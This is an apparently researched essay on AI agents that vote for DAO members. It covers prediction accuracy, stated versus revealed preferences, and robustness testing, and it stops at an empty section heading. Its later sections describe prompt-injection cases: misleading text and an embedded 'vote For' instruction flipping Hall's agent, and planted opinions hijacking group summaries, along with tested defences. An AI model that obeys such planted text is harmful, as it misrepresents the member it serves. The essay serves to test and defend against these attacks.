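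The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model from 2026, to predict each person's answers to 150 survey questions. With demographics, the model scored 60.4%, barely better than always giving the most common answer. It scored 59.7% with a paragraph the person had written about herself, 69.4% with the interview alone, and 69.3% with her answers to the other survey questions alone. With both the interview and the survey answers, it scored 72.8%.

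On yes-or-no questions, which most resemble votes, the model matched 75.2% of answers when given only demographics and 83.8% when given the interview and survey. A DAO that tested an agent on such questions might consider 75.2% a good score, even though the agent would know almost nothing about the member.

To prevent leakage, Park and colleagues always withheld the answer that the model had to predict, and they removed 27 survey questions that the interviewer had also asked in nearly the same words. The interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and clues to the answer for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Using this information is legitimate, but it helps most with facts about a person's life. The interview was better than the survey for questions about work,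 background and religion, but worse for questions about attitudes, which are usually what a voting agent needs.

The interviews could also have been much shorter. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each one, leaving about 24 minutes, the model still matched 67.1% of answers. It matched 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary. An agent could therefore store a page or two of notes and lose little accuracy, at least on broad questions like these. The member could also check a summary for mistakes much more easily than a long transcript.

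More information narrowed some gaps in accuracy between groups. With demographics alone, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups and by 6.9 points between educational groups. With the interview and survey, these gaps fell to 5.2 and 2.7 points. But the gap between people who attend religious services more often and those who attend less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

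People who dropped out before the follow-up survey were harder to predict. The model matched 68.3% of their answers from the interview and survey, about four percentage points less than for everyone else. They had also done worse on questions that checked whether they understood the games, so some of them may have been less attentive. Voting agents could therefore be less accurate for inattentive members, who are among those most likely to want one.

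The extra information from the interview and survey didn't improve predictions in the economic games. In one game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21, less than any of these errors. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money is at stake. Votes on a DAO's budget may be hard to predict for the same reason.

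This study is often known for the 85% figure from its first version, which used GPT-4o, but that figure was a normalised accuracy, not an agreement rate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) still uses it to estimate that an interview improves accuracy by about 15 points over demographics. Measured as plain agreement, the advantage with Claude Opus 5.5 is 9 points. Three of the researchers have co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

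### Why digital twins did worse

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a specific person. An earlier project, Twin-2K-500, built twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions and reported an accuracy of 72%. It didn't test how accurate the same model would be if given only their demographics.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. Peng and colleagues then measured how close each twin came to its human:

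accuracy = 1 − |human's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If the human answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so it equals an agreement rate only when the question has two answers. Random answers score 0.629.

The twins' accuracy was 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about the person and 0.734 with no information about them. The personality tests and puzzles therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, and the 0.002 difference could easily be chance. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no information than to those of the people they represented.

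The full information did help the twins tell people apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the twins had only demographics and 0.08 when they had no information. The correlation was lower on political questions. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model with only demographics might answer 3 for both. A model with more information might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still one point off for each.

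This could matter a lot for a vote. If everybody above 3 votes yes, the model with only demographics gets one of the two votes wrong, and the better-informed model gets both right. With a different cut-off, the extra information might not help. So the poor accuracy scores don't prove that this information would be useless to a voting agent, although a correlation of 0.20 is a weak basis for one.

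Some of the twins' errors were systematic. The twins expressed more support than their humans for government regulation of fees and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They also tended to answer factual questions correctly when their humans got them wrong. Such knowledge may help an agent that is meant to vote as its member would after reading the proposal. But an agent that favours regulation more than its member does would misrepresent her even if she had read everything.

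Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that a survey improved predictions by 9 points. The results most likely differ because the surveys covered different subjects. More than half of the questions behind the twins were about personality, and many of the rest tested reasoning or economic preferences, while the new studies asked about other things. Park and colleagues used answers about politics, religion and family to predict other answers on the same subjects.

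An exploratory test in the same paper, using GPT-4o and 100 of the participants, supports this explanation. When the researchers withheld only the answer to be predicted, predictions from the survey answers were 64.3% accurate. When they also withheld the other answers in the same block of questions, accuracy fell to 60.2%. So a good part of the survey's predictive value came from closely related questions. The same is probably true of votes, so a member's last three votes on marketing grants may predict her next one better than a hundred answers about her personality.

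### Do newer models help?

Better language models have improved predictions, but not by enough to make up for missing information. Claude Opus 5.5 matched about 4 percentage points more of the survey answers than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the improvement was similar whether the models had demographics or an interview and survey. An interview adds 9 points to Opus 5.5's score with demographics.

Park and colleagues also gave the interviews of 50 participants to a series of OpenAI models. Accuracy rose by 5 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached about 70% and tied with Claude Opus 5.5. The cheaper models improved faster, from 59% of answers matched by GPT-4o mini to 68% by GPT-6 Luna, which was about one point behind its full-size counterpart.

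Peng and colleagues tried other models too, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. No version of the twins achieved a correlation above about 0.23, and the best one used GPT-4.1. The Stanford agents might have scored a few points higher with a larger model than Haiku, but on this evidence a larger model alone would not have raised their score from 62% to 90%.

Park and colleagues raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.5-27B from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best score in the study, by fine-tuning it on other participants' answers to the same questions. When given only a person's demographics, the fine-tuned model was 62.2% accurate, so the training helped mainly when the model also had detailed information about the person. A DAO doesn't have other members' answers to the same question before voting opens. It could train the model on how members voted on older proposals, but nobody has shown that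 this would work as well.

### Which information helps most?

The scores below come from different tasks, so they don't show which agent was best. A choice between two presidential candidates is much easier to predict than an answer to a survey question with five options. The useful comparisons are between each score and its baseline, and between rows for the same task.

| Task and model | What the model knew about the person | Score | Baseline |
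|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no shareholder votes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | A conversation about her views | 62% | 50%, coin flip |
| Choices between two Brazilian policies, four best fine-tuned models | Demographics, including ideology | 69–77% | 50%, coin flip |
| US presidential votes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 | Demographics, including ideology | about 85% | 50%, coin flip |
| US survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 | Demographics, including ideology | 60.4% | 59.3%, most common answer |
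| Same | A paragraph she wrote about herself | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Same | Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Same | A two-hour interview | 69.4% | 59.3% |
| Same | The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 59.3% |
| New survey questions, GPT-4.1 (closeness, not agreement) | Demographics, including ideology | 0.746 | 0.734, no information |
| Same | Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.734 |

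Demographics are the weakest basis for a personal agent. They work for party politics, where ideology decides most votes, but elsewhere they improve accuracy by about a point over a fixed answer or a model given no information about the person.

Past answers and interviews help much more, if they cover the right subjects. The two worked equally well in the survey, and the survey took much less time than the interviews. The median participant spent 55 minutes on all the questionnaires and games together. For a voting agent, past votes are probably the best kind of past answer, since they concern the same sort of decision. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites Small and colleagues (2023), who found that language models given a person's earlier votes on policy statements could predict her votes on new ones accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. Members who have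 never voted could answer questions about old proposals instead.

An interview is worth adding even when a member has a long voting record. In the survey, combining the two sources raised accuracy by more than 3 points over either alone. An interviewer can also ask about subjects the member has never voted on, as the Stanford student did when she asked for harder questions.

Many builders start with stated principles, which have the least evidence behind them. The self-written paragraphs in the survey did no better than demographics, but participants had described their background and personality, not how they would vote. The Stanford students gave their agents much more relevant principles. The agents' average of 62% isn't encouraging, but nobody knows how they would have done with twenty past votes instead. To find out, a DAO could create three versions of each member's agent, one with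 her principles, one with her past votes and one with both, and have them all vote on the same new proposals before she does.

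## What should count when members say one thing and vote another?

An agent that knows both a member's principles and her past votes will eventually find conflicts between them. Her stated preference is what she says she wants in an interview, survey or forum, while her revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while behaviour also reflects circumstances and trade-offs.

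### What a vote reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, without reference to anything in people's minds. The proposal was very influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed it.

A member's vote shows what she wanted only if we also know what she believed she was voting for. Suppose she votes for a grant because she thinks it pays for security work, and it turns out to pay for billboards. Under Samuelson's definition, she prefers whatever she voted for, so there is no conflict to resolve when her votes contradict her words, but she also could never vote by mistake, as she did here.

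A member's vote also depends on her options. If a ballot offers a marketing budget of $50,000 or $200,000 and no way to reject both, a member who would rather spend nothing will pick $50,000, and the record will show her supporting marketing. In the usual economic model, as *Rationality preferences and utility theory* describes it, a person's constraints and beliefs determine which actions she thinks she can take, and she takes the one she ranks highest. Nobody can infer her ranking from her action without knowing her constraints and beliefs. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew the person's beliefs.

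Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences are real mental states, which researchers infer from behaviour much as physicists infer electrons. A personal agent needs something like this view. If a member has a real opinion about marketing, her words and her votes are both evidence of it, and either can mislead.

### One member, two agents

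Suppose a member tells an interviewer that she opposes marketing grants, but she has voted for eight of the last ten. An agent given only the interview votes against every marketing grant, while a second agent given only her voting record votes for every one. When ten new marketing grants come up, she says no to all of them in a questionnaire, then votes for eight.

| | Matches her answers | Matches her votes |
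|---|---|---|
| Agent built from her words | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Agent built from her votes | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The builder could advertise either agent with a good score. Both give fixed answers, so neither has learned much, but a cleverer agent would not remove the conflict. Whenever her answer and her vote differ on a yes-or-no proposal, an agent that votes must match exactly one of them. If d is the share of proposals on which they differ, then

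agreement with her answers + agreement with her votes ≤ 2 − d

This member's answers and votes differ on eight of ten questions (d = 0.8), so an agent's rates of agreement with each can't add up to more than 120%. An agent that predicted every one of her votes would still contradict eight of her ten answers. The builder has to decide whether to measure the agent against her answers or her votes, and that depends on why they differ.

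### Why words and votes differ

| Cause | How it could produce this member's record | What it discredits |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given to look good | She thinks the forum respects thrifty members | Her words |
| Hypothetical questions | Saying no in an interview has no consequences | Her words |
| Strategic voting | She backs marketing in return for support for her own project | Her votes |
| Following large holders | She votes For because the largest holder already has | Her votes |
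| Not reading the proposal | She approves grants out of habit | Her votes |
| A change of mind | She liked marketing until last month | Whichever is older |
| Views formed when asked | She had no opinion until the interviewer raised the subject | Both, to some extent |

The last column has exceptions. If a member follows a large holder because she trusts his judgement on marketing, and wants her agent to do the same, her votes are good evidence of what she wants. Strategic voting is also less of a problem on simple yes-or-no votes. A member who cares only about the current result has no reason to vote against her own view, so she would do so only because of a deal or a worry about later votes. With three or more options, she might vote strategically without either, by backing the least bad option that can win.

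The order of a member's votes may show that she changed her mind. If she voted against two grants out of ten, the chance that those two would be the most recent in a random order is 1 in 45. If they were the third and the seventh, her record gives no sign of a change, although she might have changed her mind after the tenth.

There may also be no conflict between what a member says and how she votes. The tester may have labelled a developer conference as marketing when she considers it education. Anyone looking for a cause should first check that she and the tester mean the same thing by "marketing".

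### Surveys checked against real votes

Switzerland is a good place to compare what people say with how they vote because its citizens vote on policies several times a year. In the two or three weeks after each federal vote, interviewers telephone about 1,000 eligible voters and ask how they voted. *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?* (Funk, 2013) compared their answers with the official results of 184 votes held between 1987 and 2007. The reported share of yes votes differed from the real share by 4.7 percentage points on average. In about half of the votes, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

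The largest gap concerned a law to improve conditions for working mothers. Of the survey respondents, 72% said they had voted for it, but only 55% of actual votes were in favour. Fewer than half of the people contacted usually took part, so some opponents may have declined the interview rather than lied. But this would explain the whole gap only if supporters were about twice as likely as opponents to answer.

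Funk found the biggest distortions on subjects where one answer sounds more respectable, such as immigration and gender, and no significant ones on health or the retirement age. Respondents overstated their support for policies the left recommended, though only on votes that people considered important. Their answers also leaned towards the winning side, as the survey's error in favour of yes was 5 points higher for proposals that had passed than for those that had failed. At least some respondents must have misreported their votes, because the same person's answers about several votes held on one day shifted with the results.

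An average gap of 4.7 points could hide many more individual errors, since opposite errors cancel out in the totals. A DAO can avoid this problem by looking up each member's votes, but someone building an agent for a citizen who votes by secret ballot has to rely on her own account of how she voted.

A separate problem is that people may answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would vote. Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, surveyed voters about a conservation programme that a local property tax would pay for. Most respondents didn't know that a real referendum on it was coming up. The survey understated support, so people's answers aren't always more generous than their votes. The difference disappeared among respondents who thought their answers might affect policy. *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda*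 describes a study that made the survey question identical to the choice on the ballot and found no evidence of a gap between answers and votes.

Interviewers should therefore ask members about real proposals in the words of the ballot, and tell them that their answers will steer actual votes. The Stanford class did only the first, since its proposals were real but no company counted the students' answers. *Training AI to Govern for Us* says that the agents' 62% agreement rate is agreement with stated preferences. We don't know how the students would have voted with their own shares.

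### Politicians who change their minds

*The Strength of Promissory Representation* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2009) compares what Swiss politicians said before an election with how they later voted in parliament. Before an election, candidates can fill in a questionnaire on Smartvote, a website that helps voters find candidates who agree with them. Between 2003 and 2009, parliament's lower house voted on 34 of these questions in identical or nearly identical form. Members voted as they had answered about 85% of the time.

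Social Democrats kept to 91% of their answers on average and Christian Democrats to 73%, while the least consistent members kept to only half. Abstaining counted as a mismatch. An agent built from the questionnaire alone would have matched most members' votes quite well, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the politicians had published their answers and voters could hold them to account. Smartvote has since reported that promises and votes mostly matched in 2019–2023 too.

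Most of the changes happened because the member's party disagreed with her answer. When her answer conflicted with the majority of her party's group in parliament, she voted with the group about two thirds of the time, and she hardly ever switched when they agreed. On the votes where they conflicted, an agent that copied the party would have matched her vote about twice as often as one that copied her answers.

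Schwarz et al. suggest that a legislator who votes with her party against her stated view may have done so because colleagues pressed her to conform, or because she cared little about the question. An agent that copies the party represents her well if she cared little, but if she was pressed, it reproduces pressure she might be glad to escape. A DAO member who votes with large holders presents the same problem, since her voting record alone doesn't show whether she defers to them or fears them. It would help to look at votes she cast before the large holders voted, or to ask her.

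Members also kept their word more often when parliament published how each person voted. Publicity may make people consistent, but 30 members can demand publication, and they may do so when they already intend to keep their promises.

### General principles and particular choices

Members may sincerely hold a general principle, such as "I oppose marketing grants", that doesn't predict how they will vote on a particular grant with its own price, applicant and plan.

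*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines this using ratings of chatbot answers from PRISM, an existing dataset. In PRISM, 1,396 people first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, from 0 to 100. They then scored answers from 21 language models, usually comparing several answers to the same question. Average importance was 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality, compared with 69.8 for creativity and 54.2 for values. A DAO that asks members whether they value transparency may learn little, because most of them will probably say yes.

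Chen and colleagues measured each of the seven qualities in three ways. The first used a single feature of the answer's text chosen to match the quality, the second used a weighted combination of twelve text features, and the third used other participants' opinion of the language model that wrote the answer. People who said a quality mattered to them didn't give higher scores to answers with more of the single matching feature, but they did give higher scores to answers from models that others considered strong on that quality. So people's choices differed from their words partly because the researchers counted something other than what people meant, as with the conference that the tester filed under marketing.

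Concrete complaints were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, favored long answers less than other people did. A member's comment that one grant paid too much for advertising may also predict her next vote better than her general opinion of marketing does.

But none of this personal information improved prediction much. It raised accuracy on choices the model hadn't seen by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everybody likes raised it by 1.11. People did differ in stable ways, but half of them had six or fewer conversations, too few to measure the differences well. A member with 160 votes provides much more evidence, and people probably disagree more about budgets than about what makes a good chatbot answer. Still, the two closest earlier studies found much the same. PRISM-X went back to 530 of the participants two years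 later and found only marginal gains from training on an individual's own ratings. LiteraryTaste asked 60 readers to choose between 100 pairs of texts each, and their stated tastes were of limited use in modelling their choices.

### Forum posts and chosen delegates in 14 DAOs

In *Fairness in Token Delegation* (October 2025), Johnnatan Messias and Ayae Ide compare the interests people express on DAO governance forums with the delegates that token holders choose, and conclude that the two are "frequently misaligned".

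The researchers collected posts from the forums of 14 DAOs and tried to match the writers to blockchain addresses listed on Tally, a website where holders pick delegates. Most names were too ambiguous to match, which left 391 addresses with 15,259 posts about 3,981 proposals. The researchers used GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to read each post alongside its proposal, list the writer's interests as keywords, and record whether the writer was for or against the proposal. A second program turned each person's keywords into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for people with similar interests, and then divided the people into five groups.

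One group talks mostly about treasury management and another about the principles of governance. Two others focus on Arbitrum's finances and on running ENS, respectively, so they may partly reflect which DAO a person belongs to. The paper's sizes for four of the groups (156, 111, 78 and 46) add up to 391, which leaves nobody for the fifth.

The bigger problem is that the main text doesn't include the number of holders who chose a delegate with different interests, so we can't tell how often "frequently" is. People can also share interests without sharing opinions. Two people who constantly write about marketing grants would look similar even if one wants to double them and the other wants to abolish them. The 391 are also listed as delegates on Tally themselves, so they may not resemble holders who never post.

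Even a firm figure would be hard to interpret, because choosing a delegate is weak evidence of what someone wants. Tally ranks delegates by voting power by default and shows little about their views. The most popular ENS delegate has 6,614 delegators. Some must have studied his record, but others may have picked a name near the top of the list. In Uniswap, 92% of delegations go to the holder's own address, so they can't be misaligned.

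The same data could support a much more direct test. GPT-5 mini recorded whether each author on the forum was for or against a proposal, so researchers could compare that position with the author's own vote on the proposal and with her delegate's vote. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

### Views formed when someone asks

Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, a claim for which Chen and colleagues cite Paul Slovic's 1995 work. If a member has never thought about marketing grants, the interview helps to create her view of them rather than uncover it, and a differently worded question might have created another. A ballot can do the same, so her vote isn't necessarily her real view either.

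As the Stanford students trained their agents, Claude sometimes put into words a principle that felt right once they saw it written down. At other times, they felt they were letting Claude do the thinking for them. A member may find it hard to tell which is happening, because either way she ends up agreeing with a sentence the language model wrote.

An interviewer can at least avoid forcing a member to give an opinion. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested this on language models' own preferences, which also differ between general questions and particular choices. When the models were allowed to answer that they had no preference between two values, the preferences they did state matched their later forced choices much better. People may not behave like language models, but "no opinion" is an easy option to add. The agent's builder could also ask the same question a week later in other words. If the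 member's answer flips, the agent shouldn't treat either answer as her principle.

### Which source should the agent follow?

The simplest remedy is for the agent to follow each member's latest vote. This accounts for changes of mind and is easy for members to understand. But if a member cast that vote without reading the proposal, or as part of a deal, the agent will repeat it until she votes again, which may not happen for years once she has handed her voting over to the agent.

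Weighting both sources sounds like a fair compromise. Say her votes suggest an 80% chance that she supports the next marketing grant and her words suggest 10%. With a weight λ on her votes, the combined estimate is

p = 0.8λ + 0.1(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5, this gives 45%, so the agent votes no. At λ = 0.6, it gives 52%, and the agent votes yes. A yes-or-no vote can't express a compromise, and a small change in the weight reverses the agent's position on every similar grant. Data alone can't determine the right weight, because the builder must first choose what the agent should predict. If λ is tuned to predict her votes, it will end up close to 1, and if it is tuned to predict her answers, it will end up close to 0.

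It makes more sense to weight a member's votes and stated views according to why they differ. The agent can give less weight to votes she cast after a large holder had voted, and to answers on subjects where one side sounds more respectable.

When a member's votes contradict what she has told her agent, it is often better for the agent to show her the conflict than to resolve it alone. The agent could list ten marketing grants and point out that she voted for eight of them after saying she opposed marketing. She might reply that the recipients of those eight had published their results and the other two had not, which gives the agent a rule it can apply to new grants. Answering takes her a few minutes, and the agent needs to ask only when her statements and votes clearly disagree.

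But her reply is still a stated preference. She may invent a rule to avoid looking inconsistent, especially if the agent suggests one. The agent should therefore ask an open question and then test her rule on a few grants it hasn't shown her.

If her reply doesn't settle the matter, the best evidence is a new vote on a real proposal. She should read the text first and vote without seeing the tally or the agent's choice, knowing that her vote will count. These conditions remove most of the causes in the table, although not strategic voting, and they suit an agent that tries to vote as she would after reading the proposal. Old votes and interviews are substitutes, and the agent should give more weight to those obtained under more similar conditions.

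### Can an explanation manufacture approval?

Another measure needs no earlier vote or statement from the member. The agent votes, the member reads its reasons, and the tester records whether she endorses the vote. This measure is attractive when she had no settled view, and it allows an agent to be right about something she hadn't considered. It also suits agents on the trustee model, which may depart from her wishes if they can justify doing so to her.

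A good enough explanation might lead a member to endorse anything. Chen and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and others, which showed that people can explain choices they never made. In the chatbot ratings, length and formatting were related to people's scores at least as strongly as the text measures of the qualities they said they wanted. A member might therefore reward an agent for a long, neatly formatted explanation and sincerely tell the tester that she liked its reasoning.

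Testers can measure this by also explaining the opposite vote. They have the same language model write equally good reasons for voting For and for voting Against, and show each member one of the two at random. These votes are only for the test, and the testers tell everyone so afterwards. Call the shares who endorse what they see e(For) and e(Against). A member with a firm view should endorse one vote and reject the other, so the shares should add up to no more than 100%. If they add up to more, then

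share who would endorse either vote ≥ e(For) + e(Against) − 1

Suppose 80% of members endorse For and 65% endorse Against. These figures total 145%, so at least 45% of members would have approved whichever vote they saw. Some of them may not care about the proposal, and others may have found both cases persuasive. Either way, their approval doesn't show that the agent represented them. A total below 100% wouldn't rule out such members, because others who reject both explanations would lower the total.

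Persuasion isn't a problem when a member changes her mind because of a fact she learned from the agent's reasons, for example that a grant replaces a more expensive one. To separate facts from advocacy, testers can give another random group a neutral summary with the same facts and no recommendation, and let them vote. If 60% vote For after the summary and 80% endorse For after reading the agent's reasons, the extra 20 points come from the recommendation or the way the agent argued for it. Testers can also ask members a month later, without showing the reasons again, whether they would still vote that way.

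Nobody seems to have published such a test of a voting agent. Until someone does, a member's refusal to endorse a vote is better evidence of how faithfully the agent represents her than her approval is. If she reads the agent's best argument for the vote and still rejects it, the agent has probably misrepresented her.

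## Does the agent hold to the member's view under rewording, persuasion and bargaining?

An agent that matches its member on 36 of 40 old proposals can evidently read ordinary proposals and apply her views to them. But people mostly wrote those proposals for human readers. Once agents cast many of the votes, proposal writers will have a reason to write for agents instead, and other agents may argue with a member's agent or offer it deals while voting is open. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall imagines a Californian campaign in 2028 that tests its ballot measure on the major language models and keeps the phrases that get the models to support it. We can't tell from a score on old proposals how an agent would respond to such wording, arguments or offers.

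### Tests that don't need the member's votes

A tester can check part of this without knowing how the member votes. If she wants to pay for a translation project, she presumably wants to pay for it however the author phrases the request. The tester alters a proposal, runs the agent on both versions and counts how often its vote changes:

flip rate = proposals on which the vote changes / proposals tested

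Four alterations are useful:

- Paraphrase the proposal without changing what it would do.
- Swap the order of the options, so that Against comes before For.
- Add an endorsement that the member would consider irrelevant, such as a claim that several large holders support the proposal.
- Reverse the proposal, so that "renew the contract" becomes "end the contract". In this case the vote should change every time.

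*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) describes how to make two of these edits with a language model. In one, the model swaps the options and leaves every other word unchanged. In the other, it reverses the question by changing one word or short phrase, such as "safer" to "riskier", and adds a sentence of explanation. The tester should also run the original text a second time, because a language model can give different answers to identical questions.

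Suppose an agent votes For on 12 of 20 proposals and Against on the other 8, and the tests then give these results:

| Second version | Votes that changed | Flip rate | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 20 | 10% | 0% |
| Options swapped | 2 of 20 | 10% | 0% |
| Endorsement added | 6 of 20 | 30% | 0% |
| Reversed | 15 of 20 | 75% | 100% |

The paraphrases changed only one more vote than rerunning the same text did, so they are no cause for concern. The effect of the endorsements is worse than 30% suggests, because they could only push votes from Against to For. If all six changes were in that direction, the endorsements changed six of the eight Against votes. If the five votes that stayed the same when the question was reversed were all For, the agent tends to say yes whatever the question, as GPT-4o mini did when it supported both raising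 the minimum wage and leaving it unchanged.

The flip rate also limits how faithful the agent can be. If the member would vote the same way on both versions of a yes-or-no proposal, an agent that changes its vote must be wrong on one of them. Therefore

average agreement over both versions ≤ 1 − flip rate / 2

An agent that flips its vote 30% of the time can't match its member's view more than 85% of the time on average. But a low flip rate doesn't guarantee that the agent votes as its member would. If someone accidentally loaded another member's preferences into the agent, it could pass all of these tests and still vote against its own member every time.

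The reversal test works best on proposals with only two possible results. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two ways of reversing a question, swapping "approve" for "oppose" and recasting the whole question, and notes that neither gives a perfect logical opposite. A member who wants to renegotiate a contract might vote against both renewing it and ending it.

### How steady are current models?

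Larger models change their answers less often than smaller ones, but they still react to paraphrases and to the order of the options, according to research summarised in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026). In one of the studies, which used statements from voting advice websites, models had the most difficulty with edits that reversed a statement's meaning.

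*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical cases where the patient's values mattered to the decision. Each phrase about those values had ten paraphrases, some of which changed nearly all the words. The models seldom changed their decision after a paraphrase, but did so much more often when the patient's wishes were reversed. A voting agent should likewise respond to changes in a member's view rather than its wording. However, the paraphrases weren't written to persuade the models, so these results don't show whether the models would resist persuasion.

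The wording of the agent's instructions can also change its answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put 92 policy questions to models pretending to be American voters, then repeated them under other instructions. The most disruptive instruction asked each model to answer as a language model. Among models that still answered most of the questions, the average kappa between the two sets of answers was above 0.6. On evenly split yes-or-no questions, a kappa of 0.6 would mean one answer in five had changed. So testers should paraphrase the member's stored preferences as well as the proposals.

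Testers should also report which way the votes changed. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), language models that rewrote people's opinions sometimes switched them to the opposite side, disproportionately in the direction of the model's own bias. This is also a good reason for a person to check any paraphrases a language model writes for the test.

A changed vote isn't always a mistake. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gives models Swiss ballot measures in three versions: a short summary, the summary with factual background, and the full text with arguments for and against. If a personal agent changes its vote between the first two, it may be responding to facts that would also change its member's mind. The only way to find out is to have the member read the longer version and vote herself.

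### Hall's altered proposal

Hall's own agent first recommended voting no on the Microsoft proposal, as he would have done. Hall then added misleading text to the proposal, describing it as a simple request for transparency supported by large investors and both leading proxy advisers, and instructing the agent to vote For. The agent switched its recommendation to For, although neither Hall's principles nor the request to Microsoft had changed.

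Hall found a way to do this in about ten minutes. In his experience, advanced models often notice such tampering, but not always. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, so the test shows that an agent can fail in this way but not how often.

He thinks his agent changed its vote because it accepted the false claims about who supported the proposal, but it may just as well have followed the instruction. Testers could find out by adding only the claims to one copy of a proposal and only the instruction to another. The answer matters because an agent that follows strangers' instructions needs a firmer separation between its member's instructions and everything else it reads, while one that accepts false endorsements needs to check or ignore endorsements.

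Hall also altered a proposal for the agent he had built to imitate ISS, this time with visible text. The proposal asked Disney for a report on its diversity programmes, and the agent at first opposed it, as ISS had. The agent supported it after Hall added a section calling the subject a priority for institutional investors, though he admits that the section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. Most of his other attempts to reframe proposals had much less effect on this agent than on a model without ISS's principles, so detailed principles may give an agent some protection.

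He recommends that agents concentrate on what a proposal would require. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They gave models only the clauses of each motion that called for action, because the introductions often contain persuasive language. A personal agent could vote once on those clauses and once on the full text. If the two votes differed, something in the rest of the text changed the vote, and the member could check whether it was a relevant fact or only persuasive language.

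### Manipulated opinions in a group discussion

The third chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis reports a larger test of manipulated text, although its language models write group statements instead of casting votes. The material comes from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people wrote short opinions on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. A language model then summarised each group's common view. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one person's opinion with text meant to take over the statement, and measured how often the statement moved between agreeing, disagreeing and being ambiguous, which he called the misalignment rate.

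He used seven fairly small models and 62 policy questions, and kept only cases in which the original statement matched the group's majority. Statements for groups without a clear majority were the easiest to manipulate. When the planted text supported a policy, 79% of the ambiguous statements changed to agreement, compared with 58% of those that had disagreed. When it criticised the policy, 49% of the ambiguous statements and 35% of those that had agreed changed to disagreement. A voting agent might have the same weakness on subjects where its member has mixed views or has said very little.

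Direct orders to the model and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or invented statistics. This makes it more likely that the instruction in Hall's altered proposal was at least partly responsible for its effect, although his agent ran on a much stronger model. With nearly all the models, attacks that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than attacks that favoured those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

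Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defences in place | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model finds and deletes planted text | 47.7% |
| The above, and each opinion becomes a stance with a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The above, and training to count the stances before writing | 20.2% |

The filter caught more than 99% of the planted texts and deleted no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements still moved. The planted words therefore probably didn't cause most of the original 57.9%. Gudiño-Rosero notes that untrained models are bad at identifying majorities, which would explain why training the model to count helped most. Running the same prompts twice without an attack would show how many statements move anyway.

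The full set of defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. The filter may work less well in practice than in the test, because attackers can study any published filter and write text that gets past it.

A voting agent could do the equivalent of counting stances by writing down, before it votes, which of its member's views apply and what the proposal would do. This sounds sensible, but the thesis doesn't test it on agents that vote for one person.

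### Pressure from other agents

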